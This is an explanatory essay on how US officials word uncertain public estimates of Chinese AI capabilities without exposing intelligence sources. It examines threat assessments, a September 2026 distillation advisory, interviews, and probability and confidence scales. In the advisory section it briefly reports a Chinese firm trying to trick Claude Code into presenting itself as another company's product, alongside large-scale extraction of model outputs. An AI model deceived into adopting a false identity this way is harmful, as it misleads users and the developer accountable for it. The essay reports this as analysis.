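# How governments state uncertain estimates of rival AI capabilities without revealing sources

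## What does a government have to weigh when it speaks about a rival's AI?

When officials speak publicly about a rival country's AI, they have to say how sure they are without letting the rival work out how their government got its information, and without frightening either country into building faster. Much of the recent public record concerns the United States and China, and each government has only partial knowledge of the other's AI. A laboratory may release one model and keep a better one to itself, a spy may have seen only one part of a project, and a satellite image of a data centre shows mostly the roof.

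### Estimates, sources and methods

In intelligence work, an estimate is a judgement based on incomplete evidence. The most formal American version is the National Intelligence Estimate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011), a guide for members of Congress, analysts draft it from spies' reports, intercepted signals, satellite images and public material such as foreign websites. The intelligence agencies then negotiate the text, and any agency that disagrees can record its dissent. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees.

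Intelligence estimates are full of qualifiers because, as the CIA analyst Sherman Kent explained in *Words of Estimative Probability*, the things a government most wants to know about another state are the things that state guards hardest. To the extent that the guarding works, the government's knowledge is imperfect, and its estimates have to show that. Some qualifiers express likelihood, which is how probable the agency thinks a claim is, and others express confidence, which is how solid the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are. If an agency thinks a claim is 70 per cent probable but relies on one informant it has never been able to check, the likelihood is fairly high and the confidence is low.

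A source is the person, intercept, image or document that information came from, and a method is the technique used to collect it, such as interception or satellite imaging. Agencies protect both because a target that learns of the collection can stop it. Keeley (2022), in *The Imperative of Intelligence Services to Protect from Exposure the Sources*, lists the usual responses: the target arrests the informant, re-encrypts or reroutes the signal, or stops the activity while the satellite is overhead. Keeley, a CIA staff historian, thinks the fact that an agency obtained a piece of information arguably needs more protection than the information itself. Cost is another reason for protection. *Classification of Intelligence Information*, an appendix on American secrecy rules of the 1980s, notes that defeating a technical collection system costs much less than developing and deploying one.

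Protecting intelligence sources and methods is a legal duty in the United States. The National Security Act of 1947 gave this duty to the Director of Central Intelligence, in a clause at issue before the U.S. Supreme Court in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The current statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives it to the Director of National Intelligence. No comparable clause requires anyone to tell the public how capable a rival's AI is.

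### Who speaks, and to whom

No single office speaks for a government on this subject. On 18 March 2026, the heads of several American agencies, including the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, testified to senators as the agencies' annual threat report came out (Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026). In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, joined the FBI and the civilian cyber agency CISA in a public warning about Chinese distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Testing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publish findings about models they have run themselves. Presidents and ministers speak more loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*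 (2026) includes both President Trump's claim to be "beating China by a lot" and a report that China had narrowed the gap faster than the intelligence agencies expected.

Officials can also make a claim public without giving their names, which means no agency has to defend its wording. In December 2026 the New York Times, citing unnamed American officials, reported that hackers tied to China had used an AI tool to enter US government networks. The FBI and CISA declined to comment and the Chinese embassy denied the claim, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*.

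The audiences for these statements overlap, as the speakers do. Senators can be briefed in private, and a written report can keep some of its findings secret. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party drew on classified briefings for their joint report on Chinese models, and attached a classified annex to the public text. Allies have their own channels, though the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also issue joint public warnings. Companies need to know what to defend against. But the rival's analysts will also read anything said publicly to these groups and look for what it reveals. Chinese officials also speak publicly about American AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) describes an article in which Chen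 Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named two American models as signs of a leap in cyber capabilities, without alleging that anyone had used them against China.

### Three aims that pull apart

A government speaking about a rival's AI wants to be truthful about how sure it is, protect its sources, and avoid provoking a race.

The American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons is the standard warning against overstating uncertain intelligence. The Congressional Research Service finds that the agencies did not adequately flag how uncertain their evidence was. Human sources provided little reporting, and some of it was wrong. The judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme relied on aluminium tubes that most but not all agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The estimate gave readers in Congress a firmer picture than the evidence supported. The Research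 Service also sees an emerging consensus that public summaries lose some of the nuance of the secret text. In 2007 the Director of National Intelligence released the main judgements of an estimate on Iran, which expressed high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 and moderate-to-high confidence that it was keeping the option open. Many people thought it was a mistake to release them while diplomacy was under way.

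Truthfulness conflicts with secrecy because the natural way to show how solid a judgement is is to show the evidence. Even stating a confidence level can reveal too much. *Classification of Intelligence Information* lists information that would divulge the "extent of knowledge on a subject" among the categories that are normally secret. Security staff at a closed laboratory can infer from "high confidence" that somebody has good access to it, or from "low confidence" that their precautions are working.

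The worry about provoking a race has a well-known precedent. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for how a government might run its own project to build human-level AI, several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had largely driven the hasty development of the atomic bomb. This is the participants' retrospective judgement. The assessments also circulated in secret, so the precedent is a stronger argument for accurate estimates than for keeping quiet about them.

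Publishing an estimate of a rival's AI capabilities can have unusually direct consequences. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their companies lead China's. If policymakers accept that, a lower estimate of the capability gap, the distance between two countries' best systems, often stated in months, leaves them less room to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She thinks much of the pressure comes from a fear that China has some hidden advantage that the published tests miss. An official who says that such an advantage exists, but that the proof is secret, feeds that fear with a claim nobody outside can check, so protecting a source can also make it harder to calm the race.

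Overstating a rival's AI and understating it both carry risks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and that the United States should avoid provoking it. An exaggerated American estimate might help cause the race it describes, though how much depends on one's assumptions about races. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a state that overestimates its rival may sabotage a harmless project and invite retaliation, while one that underestimates it may find out too late to respond. An official who lowers an estimate to keep the public calm makes the second error more likely, and will probably lose the public's trust if this comes out.

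### What silence costs

Faced with all this, an agency may prefer to say nothing. Keeley comes close to recommending silence as the default because, in his view, only the intelligence service has enough information to know when disclosure is no longer dangerous. Pfaff and Miller, who taught at National Intelligence University, the American agencies' own college, disagree in *From a Whisper to a Shout* (2021). They argue that when the agencies don't speak, journalists, politicians, private firms and screenwriters speak in their place, each with their own motives, and that a democratic public needs "knowledge, not just faith". Neither side measures the harm it describes, and there is no common unit for comparing the harm from disclosure with the harm from silence.

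If a government withholds its estimate of a rival's AI, legislators have to vote without it on export controls for chips and rules for domestic laboratories, both of which depend on how close the rival is. Companies have to decide without it how much to spend on guarding their models. Matthew Wein, a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security, told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that a published strategy would help the private sector understand how the government assesses China's capabilities, which suggests he does not think firms understand it now.

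The reaction to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 shows how an unprepared audience responds. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it said it had built cheaply, American technology shares fell, and there was talk of a "Sputnik moment". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites later analysis that extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. AI Frontiers takes senior policymakers' professed surprise as a sign that the intelligence agencies had given no adequate warning. That doesn't necessarily follow, since a secret warning may have gone unread, but investors and most legislators were unprepared either way.

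Pfaff and Miller revive a compromise that William Colby, a former CIA director, proposed in 1976. The government would publish the politically significant information that people need for public decisions and withhold the technical detail that an adversary would value. The idea is sensible when the two can be separated, but with AI they often cannot be.

### Why AI is harder to estimate than missiles

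During the Cold War, American estimates of Soviet strategic forces gave officials agreed figures for planning their own forces and negotiating arms treaties. This worked, as far as it did, because weapons, including missiles, are objects with a size and a location, and can be counted. Some are easier to count than others. TWZ's *Can U.S. Intel Keep Up With China’s Tsunami Of Weapons Developments?* points out that warships are hard to hide and come from a few known yards, while missiles and high-technology systems are smaller and easier to conceal.

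Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". An observer can count inputs such as chips, data centres and electricity, but AI Frontiers calls these potentially unreliable proxies for capability, because better algorithms, architectures or use of data can matter as much and can't be photographed. The purpose of the inputs is also ambiguous, since a stockpile of advanced chips might be meant for a push towards superintelligence or for a nationwide cloud computing service.

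Finding out what an AI system can do requires testing it, and testing requires access. Outsiders can test a released model, which they can use or download, but not an internal one kept within a developer or a state. Public comparisons in 2026 put open Chinese models roughly three to seven months behind the best American ones, but Carlos Perez, a security specialist at TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models it has not released, so the true gap "may be smaller or larger". Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments as imprecise and often inaccurate even when testers have access to the model.

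A government relies on older intelligence methods to learn about a rival's internal model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and hacking as ways to gauge a secret project's capability. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares the search for hidden AI projects to past searches for covert weapons programmes, which relied on informants and intercepts. These are the most fragile sources an agency has. The rival may also plant false signs, and AI Frontiers notes that a country fearing sabotage would have reason to look weaker than it is.

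Companies hold much of the remaining evidence. The House Homeland Security Committee based its public findings partly on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the developer of the Cursor coding tool, on consultations with AI developers, and on NIST's testing. Governments depend on companies even for knowledge of models built in their own countries. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that in December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office issued a warning about encryption based on discoveries AI companies had disclosed to them. One technology executive publicly confirmed that he had been briefed and could not give the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Chinese laboratories have no obligation to make such disclosures to Washington. Companies that do share what they know may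 have their own secrets to protect and products to sell.

Comparing two countries' AI capabilities raises a difficulty that the missile estimates mostly avoided. The Congressional Research Service stresses that National Intelligence Estimates describe foreign developments and do not compare them with American forces. To state a capability gap properly, an agency must know what laboratories in both countries have not released, and studying its own country's laboratories is largely outside its job.

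Governments also have little time. Agencies can take a long time to agree on an estimate, and even the rushed one on Iraq took four weeks. When rivals' AI capabilities are only months apart, a careful estimate may be out of date by the time an official makes it public.

### An invented case

The following case is invented. An intelligence agency suspects that a laboratory in a rival country has an internal model that can automate much of AI research by proposing experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results with little human help. The agency has two pieces of evidence. One is a report from someone who works inside the laboratory, where perhaps thirty people know what the model does. The other is that a data centre the laboratory uses has begun to draw far more electricity. Thousands of running copies of the model could explain the increase, but so could an ordinary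 training run or a new service for customers. The agency cannot test the model, and nobody has confirmed the report.

The agency's own legislature is debating whether to slow down domestic AI laboratories, and a minister has to testify. If she describes what the rival's model does, the rival can narrow its search for the source to about thirty people. If she mentions only the electricity, the source is safer, but her evidence cannot support the claim that the rival may have automated AI research. Making that claim without evidence would probably end the debate in favour of speed, on the basis of one unconfirmed report. If she says nothing, the legislators will vote without knowing about the report. Colby's division does not help her, because the legislators need the fact that only those thirty or so people know.

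## What have governments said in public about rival AI, and how sure did they sound?

Officials who have testified about China's AI have mostly avoided the problem of stating uncertain estimates without revealing sources, because they have said little about what Chinese systems can do. In 2025 and 2026, American officials spoke mainly about what China wants and what Chinese companies have done. They seldom described a capability, and when they did, they rarely said how sure they were or how they knew.

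Each kind of claim needs different evidence. An agency can learn that China wants to lead the world in AI by reading Chinese policy documents. It can learn from an American company's usage records that a Chinese company copied the American model's outputs. It usually needs a source inside the laboratory to learn what an unreleased Chinese model can do.

### The annual threat assessments

US intelligence agencies send Congress an unclassified Annual Threat Assessment each year, and the Director of National Intelligence presents it at open hearings. It is the closest thing the United States has to a regular official statement on rival AI, although only about a page of the 2026 edition covers AI.

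In the March 2025 edition, the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030, as Dawn reported. "Almost certainly" is near the top of the agencies' scale of probability words, but the claim is about an intention. Beijing had announced a 2030 goal in its 2017 national AI plan, so analysts could be nearly certain of it without any secret source. The claim would have been true even if Chinese AI had been ten years behind. In another widely reported sentence about plans, the agencies wrote that China's army "probably plans" to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to create fake news, imitate personas and enable attack networks.

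News reports changed the wording of that second sentence slightly. Dawn used "likely planned", while The Edge Malaysia's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*, a nearly identical article, has "most likely planned". Both were describing the same judgement by the same analysts, but the second wording would make the analysts seem more certain.

A year later the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) wrote that China "is the most capable competitor in the AI space" and that it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The sentence has no likelihood word. Its first half is about capability, but it only ranks China ahead of America's other competitors, which hardly anyone disputes. That ranking would hold whether China were one month or five years behind the United States.

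The second half repeats the intention from 2025 but omits "almost certainly". The agencies may have become surer, or an editor may have shortened the sentence. Readers can't tell which from the text, and comparing wording in this way is a poor guide to whether the evidence changed.

The sentences around it do little to clarify it. The agencies write that China is driving AI adoption "at scale", at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. This describes how widely China uses AI and what resources it has. They also write that "robust progress" by "other global powers" is challenging American advantages, but they do not measure that progress. The AI section names no Chinese model or company and gives no basis for its judgements. In the foreword, the agencies offer policymakers more information "in a classified setting".

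Elsewhere in the same document, the agencies are more definite. They estimate that more than 3,000 missiles threaten the American homeland and project more than 16,000 by 2035. They write that Chinese officials "probably fear" that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will make Washington more willing to use force in a crisis. They also expect that foreign hackers will "almost certainly" continue because hacking brings in intelligence and money.

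The most useful comparison is with the passage on quantum computing, which directly follows the one on AI. The agencies describe a threshold, a quantum computer able to break the encryption now in use, and state that no country has built one. The AI section has no equivalent sentence naming an ability, such as doing AI research without human help, and stating whether China has it. The agencies may not know the answer, may know it and be protecting a source, or may have found no threshold that everyone accepts. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because missile programmes are also secret and the agencies publish numbers for those, although missiles are much easier to count.

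The agencies gave AI much more weight in the 2026 edition but added very little about what China's systems can do. Defense One compared it with earlier editions and found that in 2024 the agencies had described AI as "moving into its industrial age" and worried about new chemical weapons and about governments using generative AI to repress people abroad. In 2025 they noted Russian deepfakes and Russia's use of AI against drones. In 2026 they wrote about targeting in recent wars and about economic competition, and said almost nothing about disinformation or election interference, which officials had discussed at length two years before. Over the same period the administration had been dismantling government efforts against misinformation, so the choice of subjects seems to follow a government's priorities as well as its evidence. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads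 the new edition as a structural shift in how the United States frames technological rivalry, and expects it to pressure Washington to reconsider cuts to research budgets.

### The same judgement, written and spoken

The sentence about China came in two further versions when the intelligence chiefs appeared before the Senate on 18 March 2026. The written statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, ODNI (2026), repeated both the ranking and the 2030 aim, then added that AI adoption poses risks "even if China does completely overtake the U.S." The drafter may have left out a "not", but a nervous reader could take the phrase as written as a hint that the agencies think China might overtake the U.S.

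Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, did not read that phrase aloud. According to the official transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she told senators that "the IC [intelligence community] assesses" that China is the most capable competitor in AI. She left out the 2030 aim. The word "assesses" marks the claim as a judgement but does not show how probable it is or how good the evidence is.

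These differences may not mean much. Gabbard used "the IC assesses" throughout the speech, on subjects from North Korea to African minerals, so she was not using it to show special caution about AI. She also changed passages unrelated to AI. According to the written statement, Iran had made no effort to rebuild its uranium enrichment, but she said in the speech that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear sites. The 2030 aim was still in the assessment published that day, so its absence from the speech is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

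A bigger difference appears in the reporting. Defense One reported that Gabbard described a "China-run" data-extortion operation in August 2025 that used an AI tool. In both versions of her opening statement, she attributed the operation to "cyber actors" and named no country. She may have named China under questioning. If she did not, a claim about Chinese use of AI entered the public record without any official having made it.

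In *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, Montgomery and Yang (2026) complain that the assessment "hedges on the most pressing threats", by which they mean adversaries' current cyber operations, the most likely form of a crisis over Taiwan, and the situation in Europe. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, and think the American government habitually underestimates its adversaries. They don't accuse the assessment of hedging on AI, and they approve of its technology section, which they think rightly treats AI as something that multiplies an adversary's other strengths. The sentence on China's AI contains no hedge, but it gives readers little information about how good that AI is.

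### The advisory on distillation

The most detailed of these statements by far is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a warning that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

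The agencies state this as fact, with no "probably", and list which American models each company used and what for. Alibaba, for example, used Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models at software engineering and customer service. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls the detail on individual companies "unusually specific", which it is compared with the threat assessment's single sentence about China's standing.

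The main hedge in the accusations is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies probably have less evidence for this than for the distillation itself, since a distillation campaign leaves traces on American servers and a Chinese official's knowledge of it does not. Knowing about a campaign is also a much weaker charge than directing it. The agencies are inconsistent about whom the claim covers. In the summary, it covers the six named companies, but in the section on attribution, a similar phrase covers "the China-based AI sector", which they say has turned to "a comprehensive distillation strategy". Evidence about six companies, even important ones, is weaker support for a claim about the whole sector.

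The agencies give a reason for one of their claims, that distillation must be the "critical core" of these companies' development work. They point to the size and sophistication of the campaigns. This doesn't quite follow, since a company could copy on a huge scale and still depend mainly on its own research. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation. They cite DeepSeek's own technical report for the figure but don't offer a corrected one.

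For most of the rest, the agencies do not explain how they know. Some of the information could come from American companies' records. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs that the agencies recommend watching for, such as accounts that run nonstop or new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once. Such records would show who asked what and when, but not directly which Chinese model was trained on the answers. An analyst might infer that by comparing the models, or might learn it from a human source or an intercept. The agencies don't say which information came from companies and which came from espionage.

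There is also a problem with the dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the agencies' own date of early 2025 for R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or may have attached the wrong dates to a list covering a longer period. The main accusation could still be true. But the agencies state this claim as flatly as those around it, so the lack of a hedge doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the details.

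Officials describe the capability gap in loose terms. The advisory describes the Chinese companies as making "an attempt to bridge" the gap with American models. The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities* reports that the agencies also warn that distillation lets Chinese models continually close the gap without the same investment in research, and that better Chinese models could strengthen military and cyberattack capabilities. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* quotes a press release in which Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, said the campaigns "threaten to close the gap". Only the warning reported by The Tribune describes the gap as already closing, since an attempt may fail and a threat concerns the future. None of these statements gives the size of the gap or how fast it is shrinking.

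A reader could therefore draw opposite conclusions. If Chinese developers depend on American outputs, they may be weaker than their models' scores suggest. If copying is cheap and works, they can stay close behind for as long as American companies sell access. The agencies lean towards the second view and write that distillation brings "significantly shorter" development times, but they don't say how much shorter. They were also writing to persuade American companies to spend money on defences. An alarming account suits that purpose, so readers have reason to want the figures, even though the motive doesn't show that the account is false.

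### What officials say in interviews

Politicians say who is ahead more readily than the agencies do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in Beijing in May 2026 for President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping, told CNBC (2026) that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead". According to Lawder's Reuters report on the same interview, Bessent also said the American lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. Two months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the leading American models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, then warned that the United States risked losing its lead, according to TaiwanPlus' *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race* (2026).

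The two statements are compatible, since a country can be ahead and still be in danger of losing its lead. Neither man, as quoted, said how large the lead was or how he knew about it. Each claim was also useful to the man making it, since Bessent was defending a negotiation and Sacks spoke while Washington was debating how to regulate AI.

Jay Clayton's interviews deserve more attention because he became Director of National Intelligence in 2026 and can see the secret evidence. He also heads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy. In September he told CNBC that no American should think pausing AI development was a good strategy, since other countries were carrying on, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). It was already public knowledge that other countries were doing so.

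On 16 October, the day after the force's first meeting, Clayton went further on the same channel. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The Chinese, the Russians, the Iranians, the North Koreans all have significant technical capability." This claim from the head of American intelligence is vaguer than anything in the threat assessment. In March the agencies had named China as the most capable competitor, but Clayton grouped it with three countries that few people would place near it. He gave no likelihood and no basis for the claim. "Technical capability" might mean the ability to train an advanced model, or only the ability to do damage with somebody else's.

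Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported the remark as about capabilities "in AI", but those words are not in the quotation Frudd gives. The context was AI, so the reading is reasonable, but it makes the claim about Iran and North Korea much stronger. The public evidence on Iran that Frudd mentions fits the weaker reading better. Anthropic had reported in September that the Iranian government used Anthropic's models to track American warships. Iran's use of an American system is worrying for other reasons, but it isn't evidence of whether Iran can build one.

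Clayton was more careful when a court case was involved. In the October interview he brought up the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company meeting room. He called it a sign of the lengths people will go to, but did not say that a state was behind it.

A CNN interviewer asked Clayton in November whether China had obtained advanced AI chips despite American export controls. He answered that "it appears based on the facts alleged in the indictment" that it had access to them, according to Cybernews' *China gained access to advanced AI chips, US intel chief says*. This is the best-formed public statement in the group because it includes a hedge and cites a public document as its basis, so answering exposed no source. Clayton knew the document well, having announced a case in March, while still a federal prosecutor in New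 York, against three people accused of conspiring to divert American servers to China.

An indictment is an accusation that prosecutors have yet to prove, and Clayton did not say which chips China had, how many, who received them or by what route. Without a quantity, nobody can work out what the chips would let a Chinese laboratory do. Clayton was cautious about China's access to the chips, a claim that a jury may examine, but Cybernews wrote that he had "confirmed" it. In the same interview he made a claim that nobody outside government can check, saying without qualification or a source that America was "leading by so much" that others were thirsting for its technology.

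### What China and America's allies say

In his article, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, makes a direct claim about what two American models can do. American officials say nothing as specific about a Chinese system in any of these statements, except in the government's published tests of released models such as DeepSeek V4.

Chen's task was easier because American developers publish long reports on what their strongest models can do, including how well they attack computer networks. A Chinese minister can base such a claim on those reports and has no source to protect. Chen also made no accusation that he would have had to prove.

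The Chinese government usually denies American accusations, as it did in December 2026 over the reported AI-assisted break-in at American government agencies. That denial was easy to make because the unnamed American officials behind the story had published no evidence for China to rebut.

European officials have spoken about AI in propaganda more than about anyone's leading models. Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said in March 2026 that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level", Defense One reported. She was describing how adversaries use AI for propaganda, which does not require a better system than those anyone can download.

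### Where the certainty lies

Put side by side, the main American statements look like this.

| Speaker and date | Claim about China or other rivals | Kind of claim | Likelihood word | Basis offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, March 2025, as Dawn reported | Has a strategy to displace the US in AI by 2030 | Intention | "Almost certainly" | None quoted |
| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | Is the most capable competitor | Capability (a ranking) | None | None |
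| U.S. Intelligence Community, March 2026 | Aims to lead by 2030 | Intention | None | None |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six companies distilled American models | Conduct | None | Details of the activity, but not how the agencies know |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Beijing was aware of it | Knowledge | "Likely" | None |
| Clayton, October 2026, as Frudd reported | Four rivals have "significant technical capability" | Capability | None | None |
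| Clayton, November 2026, as Cybernews reported | Had access to advanced chips | Conduct | "It appears" | An indictment |

The officials used likelihood words for what China intends, what Beijing knows and whether chips reached the country. They used none for the two claims about capability, which are too vague to need them. "Most capable competitor" could hardly turn out to be wrong, and it is hard to say what would count against "significant technical capability". The officials also gave no confidence level for any of these judgements.

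The public statements give details when the evidence is public or American companies hold much of it, as with the indictment and the distillation campaigns, but not when an agency would need a source inside a Chinese laboratory. An agency would write this way whether it was protecting such a source or had none, so an outsider cannot tell which is true from the statements alone.

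## What do "likely" and "high confidence" mean, and do readers understand them?

In 2025, American intelligence agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a strategy to become the leading AI power. Under their own rules, that phrase means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent. They used "probably", which means 55 to 80 per cent, when describing the Chinese army's plans for language models. Readers who haven't seen the rules have to guess at both figures, and experiments suggest that many people guess wrongly.

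### Kent's quarrel over odds

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls an American estimate of March 1951 that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the man because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board, who had worked on the wording together and approved it, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

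No attack came, but that doesn't show whose odds were most accurate, because an event with odds of 65 to 35 in its favour still fails to happen about a third of the time.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, first tried to assign odds to eleven phrases, but gave up because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. Their second attempt had five bands. "Almost certain" meant about 93 per cent, "probable" about 75, "chances about even" 50, "probably not" about 30 and "almost certainly not" about 7, each with a margin of between 5 and 12 points. They left "possible" off the scale. Kent reserved it for important matters on which nobody could give odds, and did not want writers to strengthen it with an adjective. By his rule, an agency with no evidence about whether a rival laboratory has a particular internal model should write only that it is possible.

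Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets" as opposed to "mathematicians" like himself, resisted. One of them objected that Kent's artificial definitions gave language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which hint at odds when the evidence won't support "probably". Kent considered this fudging. He did concede that many readers are poets too, and will miss a writer's exact meaning however careful the writer is.

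Kent was just as suspicious of "appears", "suggests" and "reportedly", because writers who use them seldom explain what made the thing appear so. He wanted readers to take "we estimate" to mean "probably". But according to the explanatory page that has accompanied national estimates since about 2005 (reproduced in *If the Weatherman Can*, Marchio 2014), "we assess" only signals that a judgement follows. A reader trained on Kent's essay might therefore take Tulsi Gabbard's "the IC assesses" to mean odds of three to one, although the phrase implies no particular odds under the newer definition.

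Kent also writes that when analysts had no basis for an estimate, officials would not accept "impossible to estimate" as an answer and might threaten to ask someone who knew less. His example is a request for the number and type of long-range missiles China would have in several years. The analysts sometimes gave in and produced figures, which they labelled as planning assumptions. They overprinted one set of tables in red, in case somebody separated the numbers from the warnings. A legislator who demands to know the AI capability gap in months could put today's analysts in the same position.

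### The American and British scales

Analysts in all the American intelligence agencies must follow the current scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Britain has its own "probability yardstick", which is similar enough for a reader to confuse the two.

| American term | American range | Nearest British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
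| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

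The American bands share endpoints, so a probability of 20 per cent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who settles on 52 per cent has no word for it. NATO's scale differs from both, and its "likely" covers 60 to 90 per cent. Allied officials who read one another's reports without checking which scale applies can disagree about a judgement without realising it.

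"Unlikely" is the American term most apt to mislead. An analyst who sees a 40 per cent chance that a rival has automated AI research would be following the directive by calling it "unlikely", and many readers would then stop worrying. Kent saw the same problem in his own scale. He wrote that a 30 per cent chance of something dangerous is highly significant, but "improbable" makes it sound negligible. He recommended using a few more words to describe such a chance.

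The directive applies only to the intelligence agencies. Presidents, Treasury secretaries and CISA, which is not an intelligence agency, don't have to follow its definition of "likely". CISA helped to issue the distillation advisory, so where the advisory uses "likely" about the Chinese government's awareness, the word may mean 55 to 80 per cent or may have its ordinary meaning.

### Likelihood and confidence

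Under Directive 203, analysts should state separately how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. Likelihood runs from nearly 0 to nearly 100 per cent. Confidence usually has three grades, which the explanatory page in national estimates defines loosely. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible but too thin or too little corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is doubtful or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the source.

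Under the directive, analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that the laboratory probably has the model" breaks the rule, because a hurried reader may remember "high confidence" and forget "probably". The permitted version takes two sentences, such as "The laboratory probably has the model. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one unconfirmed report." (The second sentence would help a legislator, and also the laboratory's security staff.)

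The rule that analysts must separate likelihood from confidence came from readers' complaints. According to a 2019 research paper from National Intelligence University, later released by ODNI (2024), confusing statements of confidence frustrated senior officials. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, ordered analysts to separate the two in the President's daily briefing and in the National Intelligence Council's reports. The 2015 directive extended this requirement to every agency.

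The paper's main criticism is that nobody had properly defined confidence. The 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state a level of confidence but did not explain the levels. Most agencies adopted high, moderate and low, then applied different tests. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also counted the assumptions behind a judgement, the difficulty of the question or the risk that the target was deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore agree about the evidence and still report different levels. The paper also describes an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate". The 2015 revision still doesn't define the three levels, and agencies were issuing new guidance on them as late as December 2018. Colleagues consulted for the paper were asked whether to keep confidence levels at all.

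Even the paper's illustration is open to dispute. The paper calls it plausible to say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but nonsensical to say with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade.

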